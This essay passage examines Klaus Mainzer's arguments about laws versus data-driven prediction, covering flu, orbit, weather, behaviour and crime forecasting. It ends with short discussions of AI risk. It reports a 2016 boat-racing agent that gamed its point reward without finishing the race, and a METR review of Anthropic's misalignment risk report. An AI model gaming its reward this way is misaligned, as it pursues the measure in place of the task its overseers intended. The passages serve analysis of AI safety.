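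Mainzer and Chua extended their argument to nature in a second book, *Local Activity Principle*. A cell here can be any small unit, such as a nerve cell or a chemical reactor. It is locally active if it can use a supply of energy to amplify small disturbances, as a transistor does. Chua showed that cells without this ability settle into a uniform state when ordinary diffusion connects them. Cells at what he calls the edge of chaos stay at rest on their own but can start oscillating when connected.

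Researchers need a cell's equations to test it mathematically for local activity and rule out conditions under which no pattern can form. Mainzer told Faszination Forschung that accurate forecasts of such patterns were possible only if the basic equations were known. Many of the things people want to forecast have no known equations.

### Google's flu forecasts

The best-known attempt to replace laws with patterns in data was Google's prediction of influenza. In his introduction, Mainzer credits Google with predicting an epidemic in 2009 from correlations alone, without waiting for the health authorities or using a medical model. Google's engineers had compared 50 million common search terms with official American records of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 terms that matched best.

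In the year Mainzer's book came out, David Lazer and three colleagues reviewed the results in *Science*. They found that Google's program had completely missed the swine flu pandemic of 2009, which came outside the usual season. After Google revised the program, its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The engineers had only 1,152 data points to match with their 50 million search terms, so some terms were bound to fit by chance. Searches for high school basketball, for instance, rise in winter, as flu does. Google also kept changing its search engine, which changed what people typed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

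Lazer and colleagues improved on Google's flu forecasts without a theory of influenza, even though the forecasts' failure looks like a clear example of Mainzer's warning about accidental correlations. They got better estimates simply by projecting the official figures forward, even when those were three weeks old, and better ones still by combining them with Google's. Google's forecasts failed because of poor statistical methods, and better methods would have improved them.

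### Planets without gravity

A more direct test is to give a computer data known to follow a law and check whether it finds the law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with planetary orbits. They simulated ten million sequences of positions in solar systems with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, to predict the next position. The network had 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

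They then trained the network further, on a small number of examples, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. A second program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave a much simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities. The formula search recovered Newton's law from that method's answers all five times.

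So a system can forecast orbits almost perfectly without using anything like Newton's law. However, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that this result depends on how the network was built. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead used plain coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

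That last change decided what the network learned. By Newton's laws, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is the position, Δt the time between observations and a the acceleration due to gravity. A network that has only the last two positions still needs the acceleration, and Liu and colleagues could read the force off its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999. A network that had 100 positions fitted an ellipse to them, as Kepler did, and encoded the force less precisely, with an R² of about 0.9.

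The network with the longer memory also made better long-range forecasts, because it was less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two networks by accuracy alone would therefore have favored Kepler's model over Newton's. This supports Mainzer's view that a law is more than a device for prediction. He could also point out that Liu and colleagues restricted the network to two positions because they knew the form of Newton's laws, and found the force because they knew what to look for. But the assumption that only the recent past matters is far weaker than the law of gravitation, and the network learned the rest from the data. The experiment covered only part of the law, since the pull of the sun was the same in every orbit.

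The gap between success and understanding also appears in tasks unrelated to planets. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examines three leading systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole, by predicting the effects of their own actions. Systems trained on camera images could do the task well even as their predictions drifted away from what happened. When one system had to plan using only its predictions, its performance collapsed on two of the three tasks.

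All these networks were small and were trained on only one kind of data. A large language model can state Newton's law because the law is in its training texts, but that doesn't mean it will use the law unprompted. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 a planet's positions and a few values of the force, without saying what the values represented. The models filled in the missing values, mostly poorly. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

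### Weather forecasts from data

Meteorologists have long known the relevant laws, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) forecasts the weather by solving the equations of physics on supercomputers. Since February 25, 2025, it has also run a machine-learned system, AIFS, as part of its regular service, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The learned system now forecasts better in most respects. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that its errors are 5 to 15 percent lower than the physical model's for most variables in the medium range. After an upgrade in May 2026, ECMWF reported that the learned system also did better on waves and snow cover.

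The strongest evidence against Mainzer is that a neural network given no equations forecasts the weather better than a physical model built on them. One likely reason is that no computer can solve the equations finely enough to follow every cloud, so the physical model has to rely on approximations that a network can improve on.

But the data used to train AIFS was itself produced partly with a physical model. AIFS learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that Ewan Pinnington of ECMWF describes in a 2026 presentation as "blended observations and physics". Weather stations and satellites leave gaps, which ECMWF fills by combining the measurements with short forecasts from its physical model. According to ECMWF, the version of AIFS that produces many forecasts at once to show the range of possible weather was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022 and then on more recent analyses.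 AIFS also starts each forecast from an analysis made with the physical model.

ECMWF is now testing whether it can leave out this step. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (3 November 2026) describes an experimental system that produces forecasts directly from measurements and can capture significant weather events. If such a system matches AIFS, Mainzer can no longer say that good forecasts depend on physics in the data.

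Even then, the network would do more than catalogue past weather. Van den Dool estimates that 44 years of records are far too few to find a day that matches today. AIFS can work with so few because it learns how the weather develops from one state to the next, as Lang and Magnusson describe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, and can apply this to states that are not in the records. What it learns is closer to a law than to a list of correlations, but nobody can write it down or derive it from anything more basic.

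### Norvig's defence

When Mainzer retired, his colleagues honoured him with *Berechenbarkeit der Welt?* ("Is the World Computable?"; Pietsch, Wernecke and Ott 2017), a collection of essays from fields as far apart as cosmology and psychology that included views opposed to his. Pietsch and Wernecke opened it with ten theses on Big Data and computability. They think the growth in data has reopened the question of how far the physical, psychological and social world is computable. Pietsch had already rejected the usual choice between correlations and causes. His 2016 paper, *The Causal Nature of Modeling with Big Data*, argued that algorithms can identify causes by comparing cases that differ in one relevant respect, if the data cover enough different circumstances. This gives data a larger role than Mainzer does, but someone must still judge which circumstances are relevant.

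The first essay after the theses is by Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google. In 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky had complained that machine learning researchers counted approximating "unanalyzed data" as success. *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* is Norvig's reply. He argues that accurate description has always been a large part of science, and that even Newton's law of gravitation is partly a trained model, because physicists have to estimate the gravitational constant from experiments.

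Norvig tests the spelling rule "I before E except after C" on a trillion words of English. "I before E" alone is right 79 percent of the time, but adding "except after C" lowers this to 75 percent, because words like "science" and "species" outnumber those like "receive". He grants that a table of letter sequences could be far more accurate than either rule and still give no concise insight into spelling. He says a model would need to include sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from to provide that insight.

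Another of Norvig's examples comes close to Mainzer's idea of a law. If each of n judges shakes hands with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. For a court of up to nine judges, a table of ten numbers gives the same answers, and Norvig calls the two the same theory. But he admits that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a tenth judge, because it gives 45 and the table has no entry for ten.

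Norvig and Mainzer agree that science needs both facts and theories, but they disagree about how much of the world short formulas can describe. Norvig thinks languages are products of evolution and cultural change, full of exceptions and borderline cases, so an accurate description of one has to be long and probabilistic. Mainzer can always hope that someone will find a shorter description, because no general test can rule one out.

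## Predicting people, and the dangers Mainzer saw

Physicists can write down equations for the planets and the weather. For people, Mainzer once hoped that the equations might come from the brain.

### From nerve cells to thoughts

The best-known equations for a nerve cell come from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked with the giant nerve fibre of the squid and published them in 1952. A nerve cell keeps a voltage across its membrane and fires when that voltage briefly reverses. The main equation is

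C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L).

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the current from outside. The three subtracted terms are the currents of sodium, of potassium and of a small leak. Each g is a maximum conductance and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels in the membrane are open. When an outside current raises V, m rises quickly and sodium flows in, which raises V further, and the cell fires. Then h falls and the sodium current stops, while n rises and potassium flows out, which brings V back down.

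Hodgkin and Huxley calculated from their measurements of the membrane that an impulse should travel along the nerve fibre at 18.8 metres per second, and they measured a speed of 21.2. Their equations are the kind of law Mainzer calls for, since they both predict and explain the impulse. He calls this level the "machine language" of the brain.

Mainzer goes too far when he also writes that the equations precisely forecast the networks of nerve cells that underlie thinking and feeling. Simulating a network also requires knowing how its cells are connected, which the equations don't supply. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fruit fly's brain of more than 125,000 nerve cells. They used much cruder equations for each cell but a detailed map of the wiring, and correctly predicted cells that respond when a fly tastes sugar.

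The step from firing cells to thoughts and feelings remains, in Mainzer's words, a great challenge. He leaves open whether Hilbert's motto "We must know, we will know" holds here too. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, he does not argue that the step is impossible, and he thinks it is necessary for understanding where creativity and mental illness come from.

Two years later he had given up part of this programme. Lenzen (2016), in *Computer, klüger als der Mensch?*, quotes him as saying that he used to think someone might describe the brain in equations and solve them to predict what people will do. Now, he said, nobody needs those equations, because Big Data algorithms can recognise the patterns in behaviour. A quantum physicist had told him that his behaviour was much easier to predict than an elementary particle's, and he found this frightening. This is a large concession from someone who had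 just written a plea for laws, but it covers only prediction, and forecasting what a patient will do next does not treat a mental illness.

### Writing in an author's style

In 2014 Mainzer noted that linguists were already reporting success with software that writes in the style of a given author. He told Faszination Forschung that he could easily imagine programs writing scientific papers too. The software would supply the field's standard English and flawless citations, and the researchers would add their findings. He said it remained to be seen whether such programs could produce "Faust, Part 3", a sequel to Goethe's two-part play.

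Chatbots now write passable scientific English, although the early ones were notorious for inventing citations. Imitating a style has proved easier than most writers expected. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared AI models with graduates and students of writing programmes at writing short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Expert readers clearly preferred the human versions when the models had only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained a model on an author's books, at a median cost of $81 per author, the experts preferred the model's version for both style and quality.

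Mainzer (2025) writes in *Grenzen der KI* that ChatGPT only recombines patterns from its training texts, but that much of journalism and cultural life does the same, and originality there is often a small variation on the familiar. He recommends the chatbot for exposing this. His question about *Faust* was harder, because in the book he had described creative work as surprising people and meeting resistance before it convinces them. A good imitation of a known author isn't meant to surprise anyone, so the 2025 experiment doesn't answer that question.

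### How well can anyone predict people?

Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is the most ambitious test so far of the claim that data can predict behaviour without equations. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. They then trained an existing language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to predict each participant's next choice.

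In nearly every case, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than the models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. It still predicted well when the researchers replaced the spaceships in one experiment from the training data with magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a game that had two.

A model can predict what people do without thinking as they do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Mainzer could cite this as a case of accurate forecasts without understanding. But Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to find where an explanation of people's choices failed and to improve it. In one experiment, people chose between two products on the basis of expert ratings. A simple rule, to take the product with more good ratings, failed in some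 cases that Centaur predicted correctly. In those cases, the researchers saw that people were also giving weight to the most reliable expert. A rule that combined the two habits predicted about as well as Centaur, and anyone can read it.

Choices in an experiment are much easier to predict than lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how American families would be doing when a child was 15. The data covered 4,242 families from the child's birth to the age of nine, with 12,942 variables. The teams had to predict six outcomes, among them the child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted, and the organisers scored them on families whose results they had held back. The score was

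R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the true outcome, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. A perfect forecast scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

These scores were barely better than those of a simple regression with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race, education and marital status), and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome itself. An expert on families had picked them, so a simple model guided by a little theory did nearly as well as machine learning with thousands of variables, though neither predicted well. Mainzer's remark that Big Data predicts social behaviour with surprising accuracy applies much better to someone's next choice in a game than to the next six years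 of their life. The challenge doesn't establish a permanent limit, since 4,242 families are few for so many variables and the surveys may have missed factors that mattered.

### Crime prediction and surveillance

Mainzer describes two kinds of crime prediction. In the book, computers calculate how likely burglaries, thefts and killings are in particular streets, and police go there in advance. In the interview, computers build profiles of people, which requires only metadata, such as who sent an e-mail to whom, when and from where.

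He reports remarkable successes for the first kind, but the evidence is mixed. George Mohler and colleagues reported in 2015 that patrols guided by an algorithm had reduced crime by 7.4 percent on average in a Los Angeles trial, but several of them had a stake in the company that sold the software. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant effect.

His main objection is that such forecasts do nothing about the causes of crime. Ignoring the causes can also make the forecasts less accurate. Police records show where officers found crime, which depends on where they looked. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a crime-prediction algorithm to drug records from Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mostly to poor and Black neighbourhoods, although surveys suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. More patrols there would have led to more arrests,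 which would have seemed to confirm the forecast. Astronomers don't have this problem, because observing a planet doesn't change its course.

The European Union has now banned part of what Mainzer worried about. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess, solely from profiling or personality traits, the risk that a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Forecasts about places also generally remain legal, so the ban covers the profiling Mainzer described in his interview but not the predictions about streets in his book. The lawmakers' reason differs from his, since they appeal to the presumption of innocence and hold that people should be judged by what they have actually done. That would count against profiling even if the profiles were accurate and someone could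 explain why.

Mainzer comes closer to this reasoning when he discusses surveillance. If state security becomes total surveillance, he says, democracy is lost. Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA, the American intelligence agency, convinced him that whoever has the most storage and the best algorithms rules the world. He sees a smaller version of the danger in workplaces where machines organise production themselves. These machines need sensors and cameras everywhere, so the people among them are watched all day, and the controlling computers end up knowing them "better than they know themselves".

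Mainzer worries here that the predictions will be accurate, whereas elsewhere in the book he warns that correlations are unreliable. Both concerns can be valid, because an employer can profit from a forecast without knowing why it works and can harm people with a wrong one.

### Banks, drones and power grids

In chapter 11, Mainzer partly blames misunderstood models for past financial crises. The chapter covers value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed in no more than, say, 5 percent of cases. Suppose each loan has a 4 percent chance of total default. If a bank lends €2 million to one customer, its value at risk is zero, because 4 is less than 5. If it lends €1 million each to two unconnected customers, the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 percent, so its value at risk is €1 million, and the measure makes spreading the money look riskier than lending it all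 to one customer.

Mainzer's remedy is to put a whole class of models through stress tests and see what each implies in the worst case. The convex risk measures that his chapter also covers do this with a formula:

ρ = max over models Q of (expected loss under Q − penalty for Q).

The less plausible a model is, the larger its penalty. If three models give expected losses of 2, 5 and 20 million euros and carry penalties of 0, 1 and 12 million, subtracting the penalties leaves 2, 4 and 8 million. The bank should hold the largest of these amounts, 8 million, in reserve. That amount comes from the least plausible model, which a bank relying only on its favourite model would have ignored.

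This is sensible advice, but it fails if all the models share a mistake. An American regulator ran stress tests on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for years before the government had to rescue them in 2008. Scott Frame and colleagues later found that the regulator had never updated its model and had assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Trading programs have a similar weakness. The mathematician Ulrich Horst told Lenzen that sudden crashes happen because people who think alike write the algorithms, which all do the same thing. Mainzer adds that models have no foundation without a close analysis of human behaviour, and he wants them to include experimental findings on how people decide under uncertainty.

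Mainzer repeats his point about causes when he discusses war and terrorism. Big Data might give earlier warning of an attack, but a drone strike tailored to one terrorist does not change the conflict, and he adds that it would violate the German constitution. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." False positives are another reason for caution. If a test that is right 99 percent of the time is applied to a million people, of whom 100 are terrorists, it flags 99 of the terrorists and 9,999 innocent people, so about 99 of every 100 people it flags are innocent.

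Mainzer's strongest warning is about an intelligent computer virus that paralyses infrastructure. He thinks it could bring down a globally connected civilisation, because power, transport and supply now depend on the same networks. Real attacks have been serious but much more limited. In December 2015, for example, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Mainzer also worries about unverified software, because an undiscovered error can do damage without any attacker.

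### What he wants done

To counter these dangers, Mainzer calls for basic research, which he thinks governments and companies neglect because they want quick results. He also wants Europe to build information technology that respects the rule of law and is as good as America's. In the interview he compares this with Germany's switch to renewable energy, as an example for others to follow, and insists that Europe should work with the United States rather than against it.

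Europe has done better at regulating AI than at developing it. The European Academy of Sciences and Arts, of which Mainzer is president, has announced an online conference on artificial general intelligence for October 2026. Its *Conference Towards AGI* page names Asia and the USA as the leading centres of AI and attributes the fears and concerns especially to Europe.

His last remedy is for people to value human judgement more highly. He reminded Lenzen that mathematicians had reached precise insights long before computers. But it is hard to exercise judgement over a system that works faster than people can follow, and the Fragile Families teams included many experts whose judgement did not help much.

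### His books on AI

Mainzer was worried about AI well before he wrote about Big Data. The description of his 2003 textbook in TUM Emeriti of Excellence's *Books* calls intelligent systems a more urgent challenge for humanity than genetic engineering. In 2016 he published *Künstliche Intelligenz. Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?* ("Artificial Intelligence: When Do the Machines Take Over?"), which calls for designing AI so that it proves itself as a service to society. In the title of the longest chapter of the enlarged edition, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mainzer, 2019), he asks whether development is leading from natural to artificial intelligence and on to superintelligence.

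Mainzer's answer to the weaknesses of machine learning is hybrid AI, which would combine two older approaches, symbolic AI and neural networks. In symbolic AI, programmers write down rules. Mainzer and Kahle (2022), in *Grenzen der KI* ("Limits of AI", published in English in 2024), give the example of a list of direct flights with two rules: you can reach a city if there is a direct flight to it, or if there is a direct flight to another city from which you can reach it. Given flights from Lisbon to Frankfurt and from Frankfurt to Stuttgart, the program infers that a traveller can get from Lisbon to Stuttgart, and anyone can check why. But nobody can write down all the rules that an experienced driver or doctor follows. Neural networks can learn such skills from examples, though their results can't be explained in the same way. Mainzer and Kahle call the rules "understanding" and the learned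 part "perception", a division similar to Kant's between concepts and the senses.

In the 2025 chapter, hybrid AI instead means a combination of digital, analogue and quantum computers. Mainzer still calls for the earlier combination there, but describes it differently. He wants engineers to connect machine learning with proof assistants, such as Lean, and with causal learning, which uses experiments and known laws to identify causes. He writes that statistical learning alone is not enough where safety is at stake.

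The AI proofs of 2026, which language models found and Lean checked, are a striking success for this idea, although Mainzer did not have them in mind. They also count against some of his other statements. The 2025 chapter denies that ChatGPT can do even the simplest mathematics or write computer programs, a claim that was already out of date when it appeared. In 2022 he and Kahle were more careful. They doubted that AI would ever find mathematical solutions as people do, but said that nobody could rule it out in principle. They also warned against drawing such limits too firmly, citing the example of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1972 book on what computers can't do was really about symbolic AI.

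### Goals nobody intended

Every danger on Mainzer's 2014 list comes from people misusing a system, trusting it too much or making an error in building it. He does not mention systems that competently pursue a goal their makers never intended. OpenAI found a harmless example in 2016 when it trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. Formal verification would not have caught this, because a proof that the program collects as many points as possible would have been correct.

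The idea was already circulating, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the same year as Mainzer's book. Lenzen reports that Mainzer, like the neuroinformatics professor Helge Ritter, expected machines to become more intelligent than people. Mainzer told her he believed everyone who knows the technology comes to this conclusion. He wanted people to keep the algorithms under control "before the development blows up in our faces", and the control he called for depended on human responsibility and judgement.

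Mainzer would like engineers to prove that a system is safe before it is used. A review published in October 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how far the leading companies are from that. Anthropic had said that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Unlike a proof, which holds as long as the program stays the same, an assurance based on what a model can't yet do has to be renewed with every stronger model.
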